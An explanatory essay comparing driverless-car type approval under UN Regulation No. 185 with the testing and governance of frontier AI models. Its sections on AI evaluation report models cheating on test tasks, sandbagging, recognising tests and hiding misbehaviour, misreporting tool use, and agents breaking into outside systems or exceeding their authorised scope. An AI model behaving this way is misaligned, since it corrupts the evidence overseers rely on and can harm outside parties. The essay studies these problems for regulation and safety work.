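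The written procedure is thorough, but the manufacturer sets and must justify the most important number, the tolerance between simulation and reality. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. Regulators are still working out how to judge simulation evidence. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a report to the World Forum on a May workshop about using simulation for other vehicle rules, lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the points that still need agreement. In October, ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a scheme for qualifying whole virtual test environments, but it does not cover validating the individual models inside them.

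### Checking simulation against the track and the road

The Commission's regulation requires the authority to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, so a car cannot be approved on simulation alone. Lane keeping, cut-ins, cut-outs and collision avoidance are tested on a track, and the car's response to junctions, traffic signs and temporary roadworks is tested on real roads. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and curvature, so it can pick one where the simulator predicted that the car would only just pass. If the car fails there, every simulated result of the same kind is in doubt.

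Track tests can also mislead, for instance if a foam pedestrian looks like a person to the car's cameras but not to its radar. The regulation requires such targets to match the real thing in the properties that affect the sensors' readings. Engineers may also have to alter the system for the test, for instance by changing the map data so that the car treats the track as a motorway. They must document the change and show that it does not affect the result. Connected Automated Driving reports that the new UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and road testing as well as of simulation.

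Real roads have no such artificial features, but dangerous events are rare there. The three methods can therefore be checked against each other only where they cover the same situations. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research and regulation (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), recommends moving gradually from simulation back to the real world and correcting the simulator and the driving system along the way. It also warns against testing a general-purpose AI component first and adapting it to driving afterwards, because further training changes the component and makes the earlier evidence obsolete. The same applies to a language model that a developer tests in an early version and then trains further before release.

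AI evaluators rarely publish comparisons between simulated and real environments. For a simulated attack on a company's network, the equivalent of a test track would be a real company that agreed to let the model attack it, with its usual staff and imperfectly maintained computers. Security firms carry out such agreed attacks with human testers. Until evaluators do something similar with models, they have to assume that the simulation is close enough to a real network.

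### What an AI test has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions a developer makes when it argues from test results that a model is safe. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. For existing models, they identify three assumptions and find all three easier to justify for misuse by people than for harm by a model acting on its own.

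| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own | Counterpart for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators can find every route that attackers would find | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss | The scenarios include every relevant danger |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify it | A car that passes on the track will also pass on the road |
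| Evaluators have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have better access than users | Unclear how to justify it | Rarely in doubt, since the maker wants the car to do well |

The second assumption is the easiest to get wrong. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use a proxy, a safer task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Failure at the proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy. A model that can't find a flaw in the station's software, for example, might still persuade an employee to hand over a password.

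Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions behind this practice. Three are the assumptions in the table, applied to future models. The other four are that the precursor has to come first, that the gap before the dangerous ability is long enough to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. A developer that tested after every doubling of training compute could miss the warning if a model acquired both abilities while compute grew by half. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could feasibly track the causes of progress if developers reported them honestly. They see no rigorous way to show that the precursor has to come first or that the gap is long enough,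 and in 2024 nobody had a forecasting record to rely on.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify each of their assumptions, and have outside experts review them. If the justifications are inadequate, they say, development of high-risk systems should stop. This is much stricter than it sounds, because they also say that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions. A regulator that applied the rule as written would have to halt development of the most advanced models immediately. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept that consequence, but a government looking for a disclosure rule might not notice it.

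Vehicle regulators also require manufacturers to justify their modelling assumptions, but they don't expect the assumptions to hold exactly. A simulator may be wrong by 1.5 m if the manufacturer knows this and leaves a larger margin. If an AI developer could measure how far its tests understate what a model can do, it could add a margin of that size. It can at least try to measure this for some abilities.

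### When a test brings out too little

For misuse, evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage over the public. Evaluators could take a version of the model that has had no safety training and train it further on the dangerous task, while customers had only monitored access. If the evaluators still can't get the model to do the task, customers with fewer means probably can't either. This inference no longer holds if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, because an attacker could then train it in the same way.

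Evaluators also have to allow for repeated attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. If those runs are typical and independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A report that gave only the 30 per cent average success rate would make the model look much less useful to that attacker.

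For a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its ability. They may not know the best way to bring that ability out, and the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, then tested whether training could bring out the hidden ability without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging for tasks where evaluators can write good demonstrations. For a task no person can do, they would have none, but they could still reward successful attempts if they could recognise them.

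Evaluators add better instructions, more tools and more computing time until the score stops rising, but that may only mean that they have run out of ideas. Hong's laboratory trial is a warning, since the volunteers had strong models but struggled to get correct genetic sequences out of them. A developer therefore needs a margin for what users will learn to do with a model after release, just as a vehicle manufacturer needs one for the errors in its simulator.

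### Three readings of one test

A model may also pass a test by breaking its rules. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

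METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

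Each scoring rule has a different fault. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with an ability that the task did not measure. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have recorded a different rate.

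Driving software could in principle do something similar, by learning to squeeze past an obstacle because the simulator fails to register light contact. Manufacturers have to look for such unrealistic behaviour when they check the toolchain, and a track test would expose it. METR had no equivalent of a track test, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's own test.

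### When a model recognises the test

Vehicle regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently in tests than in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU has since required emissions tests on public roads with portable instruments, in conditions much harder to distinguish from ordinary driving.

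Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of AI evaluations and it is trained largely on scored tasks. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI call reasoning about the test, the score or the people checking the work "metagaming". In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), they report that such reasoning rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one training run. They add that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural evaluations.

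A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly lower its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, they will measure 0.5 per cent. The new version will look four times safer, although it behaves no better in use.

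Evaluators usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Their figures therefore leave out any awareness the model does not write down. In 2025, Anthropic researchers instead suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This method does not depend on what the model writes, but it works only if researchers have found the right activity.

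Results from 2026 suggest that the problem has grown. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report a developer publishes with a model), Apollo Research examined an early version whose output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment.

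METR nevertheless found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported the incidents, which suggests to METR that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes a pass criterion hard to set. A regulator cannot simply reward a low rate of misbehaviour if a well-behaved model gets the same score as one that hides its misbehaviour well. The regulator would also need evidence about how the developer trained and monitored the model, such as whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning, which may lead a model to hide its intentions.

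### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can also make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses real conversations. The researchers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, after removing details that identify the users. They keep each conversation up to that message, delete the old model's reply and let the new model answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of bad answers is the forecast for the rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the researchers run the same checks on its real answers to see how accurate the forecast was.

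The method largely removed the signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of the real ones and 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones as evaluations. It gave that label to almost all conversations from traditional tests, such as a standard set of programming problems. Asking a model to classify a conversation may itself make it more likely to treat the conversation as a test, but two other measures, based on its written reasoning, gave similar results.

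The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate of some misbehaviour was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or about 7. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026. The full paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares it with the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses before a release. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about as often as a coin toss would.

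The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that rates of misbehaviour stay the same from one model to the next. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. The simulation was closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. Many of the rates had barely changed, so the old figure was a good guess. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases, and these are the cases that matter most for a safety decision.

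The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. An authority that had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues did what vehicle engineers do when they validate a simulator. They replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with what the model had done in real use. The model and the users' messages were the same in both, so any systematic difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The mismatch between old and new users' messages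 mattered much less. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

### How far replay can go

Vehicle engineers call replaying a recorded drive through new software an open-loop test, because the other cars in the recording cannot react to the software. In a closed-loop test, the surroundings respond to what the system does. A replay can show what the software detects and decides at a given moment, but not how the encounter would end.

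OpenAI's researchers avoid this problem by stopping after one reply, before the user has to react to it. In early experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. One reply is enough to measure how often a model lies about tools or produces forbidden content. This method would miss a new model that encourages a user's delusions a little more with each message, because only the old model has shaped the conversation up to that point.

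Testing an AI agent requires a closed loop, because each of the agent's actions changes the files and pages it will deal with next. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its own employees' work with agents based on GPT-5.4 to simulate agents based on GPT-5.5, with a second language model generating the tools' responses. When another model had to tell simulated runs from real ones, the simulated runs at first passed as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, where 50 would mean that the judge was guessing, after the researchers gave the model simulating the tools the original record, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to some sources. A realistic simulation can still be wrong in ways that matter, so OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4's own records and found rates of misbehaviour roughly in line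 with the real ones.

Like traffic recordings, past conversations contain few examples of rare events. In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not measure behaviour that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The ChatGPT experiments also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and companies that build on OpenAI's models.

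Outsiders lack access to these conversations, but they can make rougher forecasts from public data. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in exchange for free access to older models. According to OpenAI, the conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. An outside evaluator could therefore detect a tenfold rise in a common misbehaviour, but could hardly verify a claim that its rate had fallen by a third.

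### Tests that did harm

A more realistic test can also be more dangerous. In 2026, several developers' agents reached outside systems during evaluations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests. The evaluators had meant to isolate the agents, but the barriers failed.

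Evaluation awareness may make such accidents worse. A model that treats its situation as a test may also treat every computer it can reach as part of the test, including a real one. Connecting an agent to real services makes the test more convincing, but it also gives the agent more ways to affect people who never agreed to take part.

Vehicle regulators deal with this conflict by deciding which tests belong where. Under the Commission's regulation, the tests most likely to end in a collision take place on a closed track, with soft dummies in place of people. Testers must not endanger staff, and must avoid significant damage to the vehicle if they can get the evidence another way. Road tests must comply with national law and pose no risk to other road users. California, where many companies test, requires a permit, trained test drivers and proof that the company can pay up to $5 million in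 damages.

Human supervision can fail to prevent crashes during road tests. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was looking at a phone. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The supervisor was supposed to intervene when the system made a mistake, but people find it hard to stay alert when nothing goes wrong for long periods.

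An evaluator who tests hundreds of agents at once has little chance of watching each one, so an automatic cut-off would be more reliable, such as one that ends the test when any agent tries to connect to an address that is not on an approved list. Before starting, the evaluator could also have someone try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, as a track operator checks that the gates are shut. The targets should be imitations, like the soft dummies on the track. If any are real, their owners should have agreed in writing.

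In this scheme, OpenAI's simulated tools are the counterpart of a driving simulator. The researchers chose them partly because repeating an agent's recorded actions on live systems could be dangerous. If an agent tries to delete a database in such a test, it only receives a made-up message confirming the deletion. The evaluator can count the attempt, look for its cause and repeat the run before deciding whether the agent should have access to a real database.

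## Who judges the evidence and what follows from a failed test

An evaluator who catches an AI agent trying to delete a database can report it, but someone else decides whether the product goes on sale. A government authority makes that decision for driverless cars in Europe and Japan, while the developer nearly always makes it for frontier AI models.

### An approval under Regulation No. 185

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no vehicle has gone through the new procedure, and this example of how it should work is imaginary. A manufacturer asks the German authority to approve the motorway car from the earlier table of operating limits. The car slows down when spray shortens the range of its sensors.

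The authority first examines the manufacturer, which needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy worked. According to Sidley, internal and external auditors must examine this system periodically. An auditor might take one known fault, such as a camera that freezes in cold weather, and trace it through the files to see who reported it, how long the report went unread and who decided the repair was good enough.

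The authority then reviews the safety case. One claim might be that the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance its sensors can see. The evidence would include sensor tests in spray, braking tests and simulations. The reviewer judges whether this evidence supports the claim, for example by checking whether anyone tested the sensors with dirty lenses. If the reviewer has doubts, the authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

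Next, the assessor runs confirmatory tests to check some of the manufacturer's claims independently. Under the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), these can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For the motorway car, a test outside the ODD might check that the system refuses to switch on in snow. A test inside the ODD might cut the detection range to 80 m and check that the car drives no faster than about 93 km/h.

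If the car drives at 105 km/h in that test, it needs about 100 m to stop and can see only 80 m ahead. Under an August 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor would give the results of a failed test to the manufacturer, which would run the same tests. If the manufacturer got the same result, it would develop a remedy and send the assessor evidence for it. If the results differed, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on the next steps.

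A failed test would therefore start an investigation rather than end the application. That is reasonable, since the track may have been wetter than the assessor thought. But the manufacturer might fix only the failure it was shown. An assessor could guard against this by testing the repaired car at a range the manufacturer has not seen, such as 65 m, where the limit is about 83 km/h.

The authority then decides whether to approve the car. The lane-keeping regulation left it little discretion, because the authority had to approve a car that met the requirements, many of which a technician could measure. Under Regulation No. 185, the authority also has to judge whether an argument about the remaining risk is convincing, so two careful authorities could disagree about the same file.

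Other countries then rely on that judgement. In January 2026, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland's representative asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Australia relies on others even more, because it belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals itself.

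A proposal on lane-keeping systems would give receiving countries more influence. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, manufacturers would describe how they had assessed local traffic rules in each territory. Authorities in the receiving countries would get at least 30 days' advance notice of an approval, time to review it, and a procedure for disputes. OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of car manufacturers and suppliers, oppose compulsory advance notice but would share the documents.

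Countries can also set their own conditions for using the vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, adds its own authorisation and licensing to the international rules (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*).

### Why the drafters moved away from fixed tests

The drafters put more weight on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, partly because no fixed list of tests could cover every kind of road. London and Danks had given a deeper reason in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

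A performance standard specifies what a part must do in a known context. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic suit a fixed speed. An automated car has to recognise the context and choose the right behaviour itself. To write a standard for that, regulators would need to know whether the list of contexts is complete, which features identify each context, whether those features differ between places, and how quickly a car recovers after misjudging the context. London and Danks doubt that such a standard is possible.

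London and Danks also explain why the authority needs to see more than results. A regulator can test brakes without knowing how the car passes, because a car that stops in time on the track will stop in time on a similar road. With an automated car, the regulator needs to know which assumptions about the road the result depends on. London and Danks therefore consider a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" relatively uninformative unless the company also explains where and in what conditions the car drove them.

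American vehicle administrators, who register vehicles and license drivers, also favour the flexible approach. In comments to the federal government, their association, AAMVA (2026), supported the draft's focus on performance-based requirements. But American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so the draft could not easily become one.

### What the critics fear

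A braking test gives roughly the same number whoever runs it, but a safety case depends on the judgement of the people who write and review it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) summarises the debate over this method. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when engineers concluded that fixed design rules did not make companies think about safety as a whole. Critics reply that a good safety case is very hard to write and review, and they worry that safety cases give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

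The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. On paper, every step of the procedure had taken place, but the manufacturer had left many of the hazards open or unclassified, and the company acting as independent adviser had not read the reports.

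Buhl and colleagues describe a rule meant to prevent this, under which reviewers should presume a system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The Nimrod's assessors began by presuming the aircraft safe. An authority that has approved a manufacturer's last five cars may likewise presume that the sixth is safe.

Authorities may also apply the rules differently. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the European Commission (2016) warned that substantial differences in how countries interpreted and applied the rules could undermine type approval. A safety case leaves far more room for interpretation than a numerical emissions limit. Because manufacturers can choose where to apply, they have a reason to prefer the least demanding authority.

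The official guidance is supposed to limit these differences. A version dated 13 November 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, is meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. But in October the Commission still listed testing the suitability of a safety case as needing more work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* and warns against treating them as definitive validation.

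### Outside scrutiny of AI models

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a very large model to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. The notice does not start an approval procedure. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice also send the Commission a report explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. This report resembles a safety case, but it is due only by the time the model goes on the market, so the Commission may still be reading it while people use the model. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

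The British and American institutes often see a model earlier, because developers let them test it before release, but the developer decides which version they get and for how long. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing by its own staff and outside groups from months to days. If an institute objects to such a schedule, it can only decline to take part.

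In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see failed runs that never appear in published reports. How much they achieve depends on whether they can publish their findings and whether the company can remove them.

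Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls has a narrower task than a vehicle authority, because a company can follow all its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

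California's SB 53 legally requires the largest developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in the report on each new model how much outsiders were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that outsiders had little involvement.

### A developer that stopped its own release

Companies sometimes act on a failed test without being ordered to. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

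The decision is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override a failed test. OpenAI gave up a release because of how the model tended to behave, which is harder to measure than a dangerous ability and easier to explain away. This kind of test also deserves to be taken seriously, because a model that exceeds its authority can get around the permissions on which other safety arguments depend.

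It is weak evidence, however, for relying on developers in general. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so another incident would have harmed the company far more than usual. The public learned of the decision through the press. No outside body had set the standard that the model failed, and OpenAI could have reversed its decision without outside approval. A competitor with the same test results could have legally released its model in most countries.

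A car manufacturer also fixes most failures before an authority hears of them. The difference is that if the manufacturer thinks the car is ready and the authority does not, the car stays off the market.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in 2024 that AI developers write safety cases before major decisions such as a release. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. A case has four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary model:

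| Part | Purpose | Example for a widely available model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | States the conditions in which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Objectives | States what counts as safe enough | The yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million |
| Arguments | Explain why the evidence shows that the model meets the objectives | The model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event |
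| Evidence | Supports each claim | Test results, reports by outside testers, expert advice on which abilities matter |

The scope includes a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and a limited amount of further training. Once the model's users exceed these limits, the developer has to write a new case. Vehicle approval works similarly when a manufacturer wants to extend the operational design domain (ODD).

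The objective is far stricter than the European figure for cars. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would cause about 0.55 deaths a year. If each event killed 1,000 people, an AI model exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.0001 deaths a year, over 5,000 times fewer. By the rule of three, confirming through experience that a model meets the limit would take 30 million years without such an event. The limit can therefore guide an argument but cannot serve as a test result. The objective also leaves out events that kill fewer than 1,000 people, however often they occur.

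Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient for a real model. They want the case to show that a developer followed its own framework and also to justify that framework, for instance by explaining why a model just below a capability threshold is safe enough to release. That would expose the weakest point in current practice, because developers publish thresholds with much less argument for where they set them.

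Researchers have since written more detailed templates. Later in 2024, Arthur Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published one for cyberattacks. It identifies ways an attack could cause harm, derives proxy tasks from them, and uses the model's failure on those tasks to support the claim that it is safe. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a case for an AI agent used inside a company. It assumes that the agent might try to steal data and relies on monitoring that human testers have tried to defeat. This is closer to a vehicle's safety case because it depends on the monitoring working rather than on the model failing at dangerous tasks.

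Developers have also moved towards the idea. In 2025 Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. The same year, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low, and let METR review it. Such outside review is an advance on 2024, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and did not have to follow its advice.

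Nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities, which is the hardest problem Buhl and colleagues named. A safety case for such a system would make this visible, because its main claim would lack adequate evidence. It would be useful only if someone had the authority to stop the release.

### Resident examiners

*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how a government might use such authority. It follows a company through its first year under an invented federal law. The law applies to the company automatically because its spending and training compute exceed fixed thresholds. Ten to twelve federal examiners then work on site permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks.

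The examiners read internal test results and the records of who raised which concern. They do not run the company or approve its research. They know the company better than a visiting auditor does, so they would notice if an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly took two.

A separate team of federal specialists tests the models. The company gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. The specialists have 30 days to test a version without safeguards, using tests the company has never seen. If they find nothing, the company may go ahead. In the story, the specialists get further than the company's own testers on cyberattacks, far enough to cross one of the company's capability thresholds. The examiners send a letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. Meanwhile, it may not use the model internally, because its own published framework requires stronger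 safeguards above that threshold.

| | Regulation No. 185 | EU AI Act | UK and US institutes | Resident examiners (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see before release | Management system, safety case and vehicle | A notice, and a report from companies that signed the Code | Whatever access the developer grants | Internal records and the model without safeguards |
| What follows a failed outside test | Manufacturer repeats it, then finds a remedy (proposed guidance) | Developer has to reduce the risk | Developer receives the findings | Developer has seven days to submit a plan |
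| Who can stop a release | The authority | The Commission, once the model is on the market | The developer | The regulator, by enforcing the developer's framework |

The proposal solves a real problem, because elicitation by one team can easily miss what another team would find. But the regulator mostly enforces limits that the company wrote for itself, subject to a federal minimum. A cautious company would therefore be held to stricter limits than a careless one until the minimum caught up. In the story, the minimum catches up when the regulator requires everyone to adopt the better test method within 60 days.

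Resident supervision gives bank examiners access to information, but they must also be willing to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Fed's own review concluded that they had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

### Staged approval

London and Danks would replace the single decision to approve a car with a series of decisions, modelled on how the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Each approval would cover what they call an ensemble, which consists of the hardware, the software, and the assumptions about where the vehicle will drive. A lorry approved to travel between an airport and three depots would need new evidence before it could deliver to any address in the city, because that would be a different ensemble even if no part of the lorry had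 changed.

Developers first test the vehicle in simulation and in controlled places to find where the system fails. They then carefully monitor it on real roads, first in ideal conditions and later in harder ones. This stage ends when the developer thinks the vehicle can operate by itself in the chosen area and the regulator agrees. In the last stage, trained engineers supervise the vehicle at first and log every intervention, while the regulator collects data on its reliability. Approval covers only the contexts in which the vehicle has met the benchmarks.

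To do this, the regulator would need the power to keep a vehicle off the market, monitor it after approval and demand changes. It could also compel companies to disclose data from every stage of development, while keeping trade secrets confidential. Regulation No. 185 does part of this through the operational design domain and the safety case, but it does not prescribe development stages.

Staged release suits an AI agent that a developer can give to a few customers first. By the rule of three, if one stage passes without a failure, a next stage with ten times as many uses could still produce about 30 failures. The regulator can choose how fast to expand based on how many failures people could tolerate. Thirty wrong spreadsheet entries may be acceptable. If a failure could delete a hospital database, the next stage should perhaps be no larger than the last, and if it could cause a catastrophe,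 the method does not work at all.

Staged approval also requires that a release can be reversed. A developer can withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers, but not a model whose weights it has published. Publishing the weights would therefore have to be the last stage, and the evidence for it would have to cover use without the developer's safeguards.

London and Danks acknowledge an ethical problem with testing vehicles on public roads, because other road users, unlike patients in a drug trial, do not consent to take part. They argue that some learning in public is unavoidable, and that it is more acceptable when a regulator can halt the experiment. The argument applies to AI agents that deal with strangers' websites or inboxes. It is less convincing for dangers such as help with weapons, which evaluators can study without releasing the model.

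### Should frontier models need a licence?

A licence would give a regulator a veto before release, which the institutes lack. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with such a veto, and explains how each strengthens the other. A company that needs a favourable decision has a reason to test more and to follow the regulator's methods. It also wants a good reputation for its next application. A developer in a hurry can save time under voluntary access by giving outsiders only three days, but under a licence this would delay its own approval.

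Carpenter and Ezell doubt, however, that the approval process used for medicines fits frontier AI. It works for drugs partly because a molecule is an identifiable product, companies can hardly hide a clinical trial, and experts know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. An AI model changes with further training, new tools and the products that other companies build on it. Its developer can run thousands of tests in private, and there is no record from which to estimate the probability of many possible harms. One condition for approval does hold, which is that few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so a regulator would know whom to watch. But it would have less control over a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

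The lack of an agreed standard is a serious objection to licensing AI models, since a regulator without one could refuse or approve a model without good reason. But vehicle authorities are about to grant approvals without a numerical standard, and drug regulators developed their standards along with the science of testing. Licensing could begin with what testers can already measure, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and leave persuasion or general social effects to other rules. Even then, AI regulators would start with less than vehicle regulators, who have decades of crash statistics and can compare automated vehicles with human drivers.

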